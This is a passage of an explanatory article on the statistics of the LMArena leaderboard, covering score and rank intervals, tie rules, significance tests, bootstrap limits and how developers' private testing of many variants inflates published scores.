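Birch's best place is first, because no other interval lies entirely above its own. Ash could score as low as 1,514 and Birch as high as 1,517. Birch's worst place is third, because the intervals for Ash and Cedar reach Birch's lowest score of 1,507 and Elm's doesn't. This count leaves out Birch's own interval, which also reaches 1,507 and would push the worst place down to fourth if included. Cedar can't be first, since even its highest plausible score is below Ash's lowest. Elm is last for any scores within these intervals.

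Arena's present spread gives each model's best and worst place. Under the earlier rule, Arena published only the best place, and models could share it. Ash and Birch would both have been first, Cedar second and Elm fourth. Chiang and colleagues designed the rule so that, with high probability, it wouldn't place any model too low. They noted that swapping the ends of the intervals would instead guard against placing any model too high.

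The earlier rule favored models with few votes. If Birch had a tenth as many votes, its interval would be about three times as wide, which might improve its published rank and could never lower it. But the earlier rule also showed ties in the rank itself. Under the present rule, Ash's developer can announce first place without mentioning that Birch might be better, and readers have to look in the next column to find that out.

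The change probably dates from 14 November 2025, when LMArena published a post called *LMArena's Ranking Method*, but the changelog has no entry for it. In July 2025 Arena still told readers to expect more ties in the rankings because of overlapping intervals. By March 2026 its help page listed the rank and the rank spread as separate columns. A shared first place claimed before the change therefore doesn't mean the same as a first place today.

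### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength score for all tasks. A model that is excellent at code and poor at poetry gets a score somewhere in between, depending on how many people ask for each. The formula also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

It also assumes that the models don't change. Developers can alter a model that runs on their own servers without telling anyone, so Arena tries to use fixed versions and lists each one separately. In 2023 it started separating versions of GPT-4, and the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. By the chess formula, people should have preferred the March version in 57% of votes.

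To check whether GPT-4 had got worse, Arena's team brought the older version back to the site. That version had left in June, so the visitors and their questions might have changed since it collected its votes, and it had never been compared with later models. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which made it more likely that voters really preferred it.

Both of those alternative explanations come from further assumptions. One is that the mix of voters and prompts stays the same, or that any changes affect all models equally. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes Arena's voters as a large and changing public. If voters become harder to please, they think less of both answers in a battle, so the order of the models needn't change, but it will change if voters start to care more about accuracy and less about friendliness.

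Comparisons must also link all the models together. If ten old models have only ever faced each other, and so have ten new ones, the votes can rank the models within each group but can't determine how many points separate the groups. One popular model that has faced both groups would fix this, but the comparison between the groups would then depend entirely on that model's votes.

Retiring models removes such links from future voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, argues that this makes Arena's rankings unreliable. Arena still counts old votes involving retired models and says they carry information about the models that remain. These votes keep the chain of comparisons connected, but comparisons that rely on votes from 2024 are sound only if people then judged answers roughly as people do now.

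### The May 2026 change in which votes count

Arena changed its mix of votes in 2026. Visitors to the site can chat directly with one model of their choice. In March, Arena began turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. It started counting votes from these battles on 12 May and said it would add the earlier ones, dating back to March, over the following month.

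The extra votes make the intervals narrower, but they come from a different kind of conversation. According to Arena, the prompts are longer and harder, come in the middle of a discussion, and more often involve code or detailed instructions. The extra votes also include no ties, because Arena discards the vote if the visitor skips the choice. Since ties pull scores together, a larger share of these votes should spread the scores out a little.

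A change in the mix of prompts can reverse the order of two models even if neither model changes. Suppose model A gets 56% of votes against model B on writing tasks and 46% on coding tasks. If 70% of the prompts are about writing, A gets 53% overall and leads by 21 rating points. If only 30% are about writing, A gets 49% and trails by 7. The change in May was much smaller, and Arena told readers to expect scores to "shift slightly", but the top models are often only a few points apart.

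Arena also found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favoured Model A, whose answer appeared on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. The second bias could have several causes. Someone who chose Claude may like the way Claude writes, or a model may continue a conversation more easily when a related model began it.

The bias towards the left is less serious. If Arena assigns sides at random, each model benefits from it about half the time. The bias towards the same developer doesn't cancel out, because it helps the companies whose models people already choose most. Even a small bias of this kind, enough to turn an even contest into 52–48, would add 14 points in those battles, twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on the November text board.

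To correct for this, Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula on its text, vision, search and document boards. In a battle from a direct chat, the chance that A wins now depends on

a − b + (advantage of the left side) + (advantage of the same developer)

The last term is positive if A shares a developer with the earlier part of the conversation, negative if B does, and zero if both or neither do. The computer estimates the two advantages and the strengths together from the votes. If models from the familiar developer win more often than their results elsewhere would predict, the last term accounts for the extra wins, so they don't raise the models' scores. Style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, works the same way.

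This removes the average bias, but if visitors are more loyal to one developer than to another, a single term for all developers will correct too little for the first and too much for the second. The two terms also don't adjust for the new mix of prompts, which Arena didn't treat as a bias. A model that is good at long conversations about code may therefore have gained a few points in May 2026 without improving.

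## How uncertain a rank is, and when models are tied

IT之家 reported that in the week ending 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text board with a score of 1507±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505±4. The 2-point lead is smaller than either margin, so it is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 is the better model.

### Testing the gap between two models

Each margin covers 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.55 points for Fable 5 and 2.04 for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

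√(2.55² + 2.04²) ≈ 3.3 points

The gap divided by its standard error is called z. Here z is 2 / 3.3, or about 0.6. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large 54% of the time. Statisticians usually want a z of at least 1.96, which equally good models would reach 5% of the time.

The margin on the gap can also be calculated directly from the two models' margins, without the standard errors. It is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4, so Fable 5's lead is 2±6.4 points. Opus 4.6 could be 4 points ahead, or Fable 5 could be 8 points ahead. The votes therefore show that any difference is probably small, not that the models are equal. Even an 8-point lead would mean winning just 51 votes in 100. If the true gap is 2 points, Arena would need about ten times as many votes for each model to detect it, or 280,000 for Fable 5 and 740,000 for Opus 4.6.

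The errors aren't fully independent, because both scores come from one calculation and the models faced many of the same opponents. An exact test also needs the covariance, which measures how much the two errors move together. Arena's published code calculates it, but the leaderboard doesn't show it. The omission hardly matters for this pair, because a 2-point gap would be significant only if the errors had a correlation above 0.9. The other calculations below also assume independence and start from rounded scores, so an exact test could reverse borderline results.

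The same calculation can be used to check press reports. In mid-November, IT之家 called Claude Fable 5.2's 23-point lead on the front-end code board a clear advantage. Fable 5.2 had 1838±21 from 1,215 votes and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1815±12, so the lead was 23±24. Two weeks later, with more votes in, IT之家 put the two models at 1822 and 1820.

Fable 5.2's lead on Arena's agent board was much more certain. That board scores models by a percentage that IT之家 calls net improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%±3 and Opus 5.5 scored 19.1%±2.1. The gap of 8.3 points is more than twice its margin of error of 3.6.

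### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Many people skip the test and call such models tied, which is right for the September pair but can be wrong for others. Suppose one model has 1508±5 and another has 1500±5. Their intervals overlap because the first starts at 1503 and the second ends at 1505. But the gap is 8 and its margin is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1, so the difference is significant, with a z of 2.2.

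The overlap rule is stricter because it adds the margins together, which requires a gap of 10. This allows for one score being too high by its full margin while the other is too low by its full margin, but independent errors are rarely that large in opposite directions at once. If two equally good models have equal margins, there is only a 0.6% chance that their intervals won't overlap, compared with a 5% chance that the ordinary test will find a difference between them.

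A stricter threshold is useful when comparing many pairs. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so nine comparisons lower it to about 0.6%. The overlap rule is therefore about right for comparing a leader with nine rivals. It is too cautious for a single pair chosen in advance, and far too lenient for testing every pair on a board of 427 models.

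### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A buyer may want to know the range of places a model could hold, which is its rank interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build these intervals from tests on pairs of models, using a method by the statistician Sture Holm. For each model, the steps are:

1. Test the model against every other model in both directions, once for being better and once for being worse.
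2. Correct the results for the number of tests.
3. Count the models that are clearly better. The best possible place is that count plus one.
4. Count the models that are clearly worse. The worst possible place is the total number of models minus that count.

Each test produces a p-value, the chance that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one in the same direction. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests and an allowance of 2.5% for each direction, the smallest p-value must be below 2.5% divided by nine, the next below 2.5% divided by eight, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold and treats that pair and all the remaining pairs as ties.

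For example, take Gemini 4 Carbon and the nine models below it on the text board for 16–22 November, using the scores that IT之家 published. Carbon easily passes the tests against four of the Claude models. These are the other five:

| Rival | Carbon's lead | p-value | Must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21±12 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 24±13 | 0.0002 | 0.0063 |
| Muse Wonder | 16±12 | 0.0036 | 0.0083 |
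| Gemini 4 Neon | 14±13 | 0.021 | 0.0125 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7±11 | 0.11 | not reached |

Carbon is clearly better than seven of the nine and clearly worse than none, so its rank interval runs from first to third. The test against Neon would have been significant if it had been the only one. The board's other 417 models don't change the interval as long as Carbon is far ahead of all of them, because Holm's procedure starts with the tests that have the smallest p-values and then applies the same limits to the closest rivals as it would if those 417 models were left out.

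This interval's 95% guarantee applies to one model chosen without looking at the results. But developers look at the board first and then promote the model that did well. To remain valid after this kind of choice, the guarantee has to cover all ten models at once, which means correcting for all 90 directional tests among them. With this correction, Carbon is no longer clearly ahead of Muse Wonder, and Carbon's interval widens to first to fourth.

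Neuhof and Benjamini compared their intervals for single models with Arena's own rank spread, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each in a public set of Arena votes. The two methods gave identical ranges for 23 models, including the whole top ten, and their corrected intervals were wider for nearly all the others. Claude Sonnet 4's range, for example, widened from 27th–32nd to 25th–35th. Arena's rule is therefore a reasonable approximation near the top, even though it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

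Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first in their results. It was 44 points ahead of the next model, and both methods gave it a rank range that included only first place. Second place was much less certain, because any of six models could have held it.

### What the test treats as the sample

On a test-based leaderboard, the uncertainty of a rank depends on what the standard error is chosen to measure. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. The paper uses 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Each model had answered every question under 100 different wordings of the prompt.

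When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as a separate observation, they had 570,000 observations per model, and the models were clearly separated. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample instead, the average gaps between models stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. With the prompt wordings as the sample, the models separated again, even when only 57 of the wordings were used. The overlap therefore came from models being good at different subjects, not from having fewer observations.

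The first analysis shows which model did best on those questions. The second estimates which would do best on other subjects of the same kind, which is closer to what people want to know when they choose a model. A company that calls its model the best at answering questions usually suggests that it would also do best on other subjects, even if the evidence shows only that it did best on the questions tested.

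An average over subjects can also hide that many subjects barely distinguish the models. Nearly all 15 models were equivalent on virology, while on clinical knowledge they fell into distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini found 27 subjects where at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

A very large sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini address this with an indifference margin, a gap that someone decides in advance is too small to matter, and test whether one model leads by more than that. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the intervals overlapped even in the analysis with 570,000 observations. On Arena, a margin of 7 points would mean ignoring any difference smaller than about one vote in 100. Carbon's measured lead over Argon in November was exactly 7 points, so it wouldn't count by that standard even with unlimited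 votes.

### Combining ranks from several tests

Leaderboards that combine many tests usually average the scores, and the average doesn't show whether a model performs consistently across them. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* proposes a hierarchical method that keeps this information by first calculating a rank interval for each model on each task, then combining each model's intervals.

For MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini treated each subject as a task. They built the combined intervals from 47 subjects and kept ten for checking. Each model had a best and a worst place for each of the 47 subjects, which made two lists. They sorted each list from best to worst, then took the 12th entry from the list of best places and the 36th from the list of worst places. This left out the 11 most extreme results at each end.

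The result is a prediction interval for the model's rank on a new subject. The interval is guaranteed only a 45% chance of containing that rank, because Neuhof and Benjamini allowed a 50% chance of missing it due to differences between subjects and another 5% due to errors within subjects. The intervals met that guarantee for every model on the ten subjects the researchers had held back. A stricter guarantee would need wider intervals.

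More data may not narrow the prediction interval for a model's rank in a new subject. More questions would make its ranks in law and physics more certain, but if it is second in one and twelfth in the other, the interval stays wide. The interval also doesn't show why it is wide. On TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, two top models had identical combined intervals, but one had uncertain ranks on most datasets, while the other had precise ranks on some and very uncertain ranks on others.

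The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones, so results on a set of school subjects can't predict a model's rank at booking flights. Neuhof and Benjamini didn't apply the method to Arena's prompt categories, because a prompt can belong to several of them.

### Why bootstrapped ranks can be too precise

Bootstrap rank intervals can be unreliable when models are tied, though they seem easier to get than intervals from pairwise tests. The bootstrap, the resampling method that Arena once used for its score intervals, ranks the models in each new sample and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this on simulated leaderboards, where they knew the true ranks. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were truly tied, but only 66% of the time with ties. Intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks 98% of the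 time even with ties.

The bootstrap can give too narrow a range of ranks because it treats chance differences in the original data as real differences between models. Suppose ten models are equally good. Any place from first to tenth is equally correct for each, so a valid interval must include all ten. But one model must come last in the original data by chance. The new samples are drawn from that data and repeat its bad luck, so the model almost never finishes first in them. The bootstrap may then give that model a range of something like fifth to tenth. A pairwise test instead assumes that two models are equal and separates them only if the gap is too large for luck to explain.

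Arena's earlier intervals were not necessarily invalid, because Arena bootstrapped the scores and then compared the score intervals, rather than bootstrapping the ranks themselves.

### Ties don't carry over

If two people are each exactly as tall as a third, they are the same height as each other. Statistical ties don't work like that. On the text board for 16–22 November, Argon had 1520±5, Neon 1513±9 and Claude Opus 5.5 1506±6:

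- Argon led Neon by 7±10 points, which is a tie.
- Neon led Opus 5.5 by 7±11 points, which is also a tie.
- Argon led Opus 5.5 by 14±8 points, which is a clear lead.

Two gaps that are each too small to separate a pair of models can add up to one large enough to separate the first model from the third. Neon's score was also less certain because it had fewer votes than the other two, but the same thing can happen when the margins of error are equal. If three models scored 1,510, 1,504 and 1,498, all with ±5, the first would be tied with the second and the second with the third, but the first would be clearly ahead of the third.

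A leaderboard can't be divided neatly into tied groups when Argon is clearly ahead of Opus 5.5 but Neon is too close to both to be told apart from either. If Neon shares a place with each of them, Argon also shares a place with Opus 5.5, a model it clearly beats. Drawing a line on either side of Neon would put two models in different groups even though the votes show no clear difference between them.

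The obvious meaning of "tied for first" is being in the leading group, the models that the data can't separate from first place. When Arena announced the rank spread, it gave a looser rule, that two models are "tied if their rank spreads overlap". By that rule, a model can be tied with one that it has clearly lost to.

That happened on the mid-November text board. Arena gave Carbon a spread of first to third and the eighth-placed model, Claude Opus 4.7, a spread of third to 14th. Both spreads include third place, so the two were tied under Arena's rule. Yet Carbon was 25 points ahead, with a margin of 11, and their score intervals didn't overlap. Eight models, including Carbon itself, counted as tied with the leader under this rule, but only three had a spread that included first place.

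Even the stricter definition favors models with few votes, as Arena's earlier ranking rule did. On the September board, Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with 1494±9 from 5,125 votes. By Arena's formula it could still have been first, because no other model's interval lay entirely above its own. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 was sixth with 1498±3 from 76,015 votes, but by the same formula it could not have been first. Gemini 3.8 Flash was in the leading group only because it had fewer votes and therefore a wider interval.

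### Did Gemini 4 models hold the top three places?

The report by 杨 that Gemini 4 models had swept the top three of Arena's text board gave their scores but no intervals. IT之家's table for 16–22 November included both the intervals and the votes:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Lead over the next place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527±10 | 4,262 | 7±11 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520±5 | 27,193 | 7±10 |
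| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513±9 | 5,555 | 2±11 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511±6 | 16,158 | 5±8 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506±6 | 18,286 | 2±7 |

None of these leads is larger than its margin of error, including the 2-point lead of third place over fourth that the sweep depended on. 杨 reported no gap between those two places, and a week later neither did IT之家, which by then listed Neon under a different setting.

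With a lead of 2±11 over Muse Wonder, Neon has about a 64% chance of really being ahead, if nothing else is known about the models. The chance that Google's models really hold all of the top three places is lower, because one of the Claude models might also belong there. After Holm's correction, Neon isn't clearly ahead of any of the seven models below it in the top ten, so its rank interval runs from first to at least tenth.

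Some conclusions people drew from the headline were better supported. Carbon was clearly ahead of Muse Wonder in the single-model test above, and both Carbon and Argon were clearly ahead of Opus 5.5. This is fairly good evidence that the best-liked model on the board came from Google, although the votes didn't show which Google model it was. Arena's overview page described Carbon as "7 points above rank 2" and left out the margin of error of 11 points.

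An accurate headline would have been only a few words longer: "Gemini 4 models have the three highest scores on Arena's text board, with third place a statistical tie." Google could also have said that two of its models were ahead of every Claude model in the top ten. The votes do support that claim, and it is arguably more impressive than a third place that depends on rounding.

### When the raw rank is the best guess

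Arena calls the raw ranking "the current best estimate of the true underlying ranking", which is a fair reply to much of the above. Someone who has to choose a model today must pick one even if its rank is known only as an interval, and uncertainty about which of two models is better is no reason to pick the one with the lower score.

The reply is right if a buyer has to choose between two models at the same price. Carbon and Argon were both listed in November at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). With no other information, Carbon had about an 89% chance of being the one that voters really preferred, so a buyer who wanted the model Arena's voters liked more should have taken Carbon. If that choice was wrong, the loss would probably have been only a few points, too little for most users to notice.

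Different prices can reverse the choice. In September, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.6. It had about a 73% chance of being better, but the interval put it at most 8 points ahead. Few buyers would pay double to win 51 votes in 100 instead of 50. The interval on the gap shows the most that the extra money could buy, which the rank alone does not.

The raw rank is also less reliable for new models, partly because of the winner's curse: the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. At the start of August, an IT之家 headline reported that Qwen 3.8 Max had entered the overall top five. The model had 1,496 points then, but five weeks later it was 22nd with 1,480±6. Fable 5's score fell by only 2 points in the same period, so the scale as a whole had probably not moved much.

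Claiming that a model is better requires stronger evidence than choosing to buy it. A buyer who picks the wrong one of two similar models loses very little and can switch later. A developer that announces "our model is better" asks others to rely on the ranking, and does so only when the ranking favours it. An 89% chance would be good enough for choosing Carbon over Argon, but a company that kept publishing claims at that standard would be wrong about one time in nine, even before accounting for its selection of favourable results.

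The case for the raw rank is weakest when someone treats the whole list as a finding. The published order can be the best single guess and still almost certainly contain a mistake. Each model in November's top ten had at least an even chance of being better than the one directly below it, but multiplying those nine chances together gives only about 3%. The true chance that all ten were in the right order is even lower, because a model that really is better than the one below it is also more likely to be better than the one above it.

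## Private testing and choosing which model to submit

A developer can get a flattering score without vote tampering by testing several versions of a model on the leaderboard and publishing only the best result, which is one form of selective submission. These versions, called private variants, appear in battles under code names before release, and the public doesn't see the other variants' results. Arena allows this practice, which led to a public dispute in April 2025.

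### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's launch post advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. But the model people could download was a different version. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reported that testers found Meta had tuned the LMArena version for conversation.

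Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. It released the results of more than 2,000 battles for public review. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to suit human preferences, and promised to update its policies. Arena also added the downloadable version to the board. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, which cautioned that the differences in score were often marginal.

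Meta had partly disclosed the substitution. Its head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, also used the words "experimental chat version" in his launch message, which Willison quoted. But the phrase came at the end of a sentence about Maverick's performance relative to its cost, and the version with the high score wasn't the one available.

Meta had entered one model and released another, so the fall from second to 32nd probably had little to do with luck. Part of the gap between the two models probably came from the style of their answers. The number of versions Meta had tried before entering one became public a few weeks later.

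### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed study of private testing on Arena. Some of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena with Meta, Google and OpenAI and would benefit from rules that helped smaller developers. The study's evidence therefore needs the same scrutiny as Arena's defence of itself.

The researchers assembled about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's released records leave out private variants, so the researchers also wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked the models to identify themselves, then asked an easy question, such as whether the Earth is round, and voted for a tie. Arena filters out such conversations, so the script shouldn't have affected the rankings.

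Based on the answers, the researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the board for questions about images. They found none from a university.

A model's answers about its identity are imperfect evidence of who made it. Nvidia's private models also output the name Llama, because Nvidia had built them on Meta's model, and several of Arena's own experimental systems output the name ChatGPT. The researchers had only one or two answers for a few of the 27 Meta variants. However, when Arena published a reply listing the factual claims it thought were wrong, it didn't dispute the count.

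The researchers also never saw the private scores, so they couldn't establish that Meta published the best of the 27 variants. Some variants may have been unfinished versions or models of different sizes. The three months of data happened to include the run-up to the Llama 4 launch, and the researchers acknowledged that they might have undercounted variants from developers with fewer launches in that period.

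The researchers suspected the practice was older. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a new Google model retook first place on the 21st. The researchers thought one company was unlikely to top the board twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a company could also have held back a finished model until a rival took the lead.

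Arena denied having an unstated policy, saying that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. In the same reply, it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. A small developer reading the existing rules could therefore have learned that private testing was possible, but might not have realized that it could enter ten versions at once.

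Arena added that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That fairly answers the suggestion that Arena turned Cohere away, but it is less relevant to developers who never asked for private testing. Cohere itself had submitted no private variants before the researchers began their experiments.

### Two experiments on the live site

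In March 2025 the researchers tried selective submission themselves. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both with good results in Cohere's internal tests. The intervals in the table have two numbers because they are slightly wider on one side. The margin on each gap combines the two models' margins.

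| Experiment | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies, 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17±30 | 4 |
| Two different versions, 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38±34 | 9 |

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right, because with margins this wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

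But ordinary noise is enough for selective submission to work. Cohere could have published the score of 1069, left out the 1052 and moved past four rivals, even though the two copies were equally good. Arena's intervals would have been correct for each copy separately, but Cohere would have published the copy that scored higher by chance.

The two 32B versions probably differed in quality. The gap between their scores is slightly larger than its margin of error, although their individual intervals overlap. Equally good models would show a gap that large about 3% of the time, so for a single pair it is reasonable evidence of a real difference. A developer who chose the higher-scoring version would therefore have gained both from luck and from a model that Arena's voters liked better.

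### How much luck can add

The argument became heated over a simulation in which the researchers drew the scores of imaginary variants at random around an average of 1,200 and recorded the highest. The more variants they drew, the higher the best score. A summary of the findings in the paper puts the increase at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text and appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The abstract of the later conference version gives neither number.

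Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It objected that the researchers chose the spread of the imaginary scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, adds that Arena ran its own simulation from real battles, using identical variants.

The pure effect of luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each measured score contains some random error. The highest of N such errors is, on average, a fixed number of standard errors above zero:

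| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors |

Between well-matched models the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, according to the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average number of points that luck adds to the published score:

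| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, luck adds about 14 points. Arena estimated 11, partly because the formula ignores tied votes. The researchers' appendix gives 17.7, which is too high because it multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that works well only when N, the number of variants, is very large. Arena and the researchers disagreed about luck by less than 7 points. Nearly all of the gap between 11 points and 50 or 100 comes from real differences in quality among the variants.

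Arena called the boost from private testing minimal. An 11-point boost makes little difference to a user, who would see the model win fewer than 52 votes in 100 instead of 50. But it can change a model's rank, since it is larger than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on the November text board.

Selective submission also makes the published margin of error misleading, because the leaderboard would show the same margin however many variants the developer tested. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest score, its interval will be too high about half the time, since the chance that none of the 27 intervals is too high is 0.975^27, or about 50%.

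### What fresh votes remove

Arena's best reply is that it keeps collecting votes. New voters don't know which variant got lucky, so their votes measure the developer's chosen model without bias. If Arena pools old and new votes, the part of the score that came from luck shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total.

For example, the best of 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each starts with a score about 13 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes, the old votes make up three fifths of the total, and the score is still about 8 points too high. Once the model has just over 27,000 votes, as many as Gemini 4 Argon had in November, the excess is about 1.4 points. If Arena counted only the fresh votes, the excess would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise at first.

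Selection bias therefore disappears over time, as Arena says, but it's largest on launch day, when developers write their announcements. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1501 came from votes cast before its release, which fits this situation, although nothing public shows how many variants Google had tested. People who read only the announcement don't see a later correction on the leaderboard.

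### Real differences between variants

A variant that is really better than the others keeps its advantage when new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7* accuses the researchers of confusing luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job". The distinction between luck and real differences is correct, and it affects how much of a large gain should be a concern.

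Suppose a developer's 27 variants differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 20 points, the spread the researchers used in an appendix example. With 3,000 votes each, random error adds another 6.3 points, for a total standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21. The best measured score will then be about 42 points above the average variant, with about 38 of those points coming from true strength and 4 from luck.

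When variants differ in quality, luck adds less than the 13 points it adds among equal variants, because quality mostly decides which variant wins. The larger the total gain, the larger the share that comes from quality. A gain of 100 points from testing 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among them, and nearly all of that gain would come from entering a better model. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of only about 27 points. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is consistent with a standard deviation of 27 points, but one pair isn't enough to establish it.

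Submitting only the best of many privately tested models can still be unfair. The researchers simulated two families of models, with family A weaker on average. Family A's developer tested many variants and entered the best, which overtook the only model family B's developer entered. Arena would have ranked the two published models correctly, since A's best was stronger than B's only entry. But family B may have contained an even better model that its developer never found, so the ranking would be weak evidence of which company builds better models in general.

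"Stronger" also means only that Arena's voters like the model more. The researchers note that a company often ends development with several candidates that do well on different tasks and similarly overall, and that a clear Arena result can decide which one it releases. The chosen model might be worse than another candidate at tasks that Arena's visitors rarely bring. Llama 4 Maverick was an extreme case, because Meta promoted the version that voters liked and released a different one to the public.

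To see whether gains on Arena carry over to other tests, the researchers trained three versions of a model on the same total amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. More Arena data raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. It did not improve scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which were 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

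Arena objected that a result on ArenaHard, which has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, couldn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The researchers had justified using ArenaHard in place of Arena by citing a 98.6% correlation between the two. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that the scores will also match for a model trained on Arena data, so Arena's objection to the 112% figure is valid. The contrast with MMLU is still useful evidence that a model can get better at Arena-style requests without getting better at everything.

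### Prompts, battles and retired models

Private testing also gives a developer data. Each variant receives real people's requests, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep all of them. When the researchers went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict its use.)

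Arena decides how often each model appears, and the researchers found large differences between companies. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the battles that the script collected. The highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Comparing the highest figures exaggerates the difference, because Google had more than a dozen models that could produce a high one. The daily samples were also small, and the OpenAI figure is based on 100 battles. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

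The two sides also counted open models differently. Arena complained that the researchers' figure for open-source models, 8.8% of the leaderboard, left out Llama and Gemma. Arena's own figure for open models was 40.9%. The researchers treat open-source and open-weight models as separate categories, which explains why their open-source figure would exclude Llama.

Many older models had almost stopped appearing in battles. Of the 243 public models, 205 took part in an average of 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. To show how this could affect other models' ranks, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. D was retired before the tasks shifted towards the second kind, so B's early wins still counted and the two were never compared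 on the new tasks. As a result, B was ranked too high and the order of the four models changed.

The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking. It does not measure whether or how much this has happened on Arena, because the researchers chose win rates that would make the problem visible. Arena accepted the narrower point about openness and promised to mark retired models clearly.

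### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider who sees a 15-point lead usually doesn't know whether the developer tested one variant or 27. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, the statisticians Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its lead stopped being convincing evidence that it had a better model.

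Take Carbon's 16-point lead over Meta's Muse Wonder on the November text board. A model that was only as good as Muse Wonder would get a lead that large with a probability of 0.0036. If Google had chosen Carbon from k such models using these same votes, and each had independent luck, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.0036)^k

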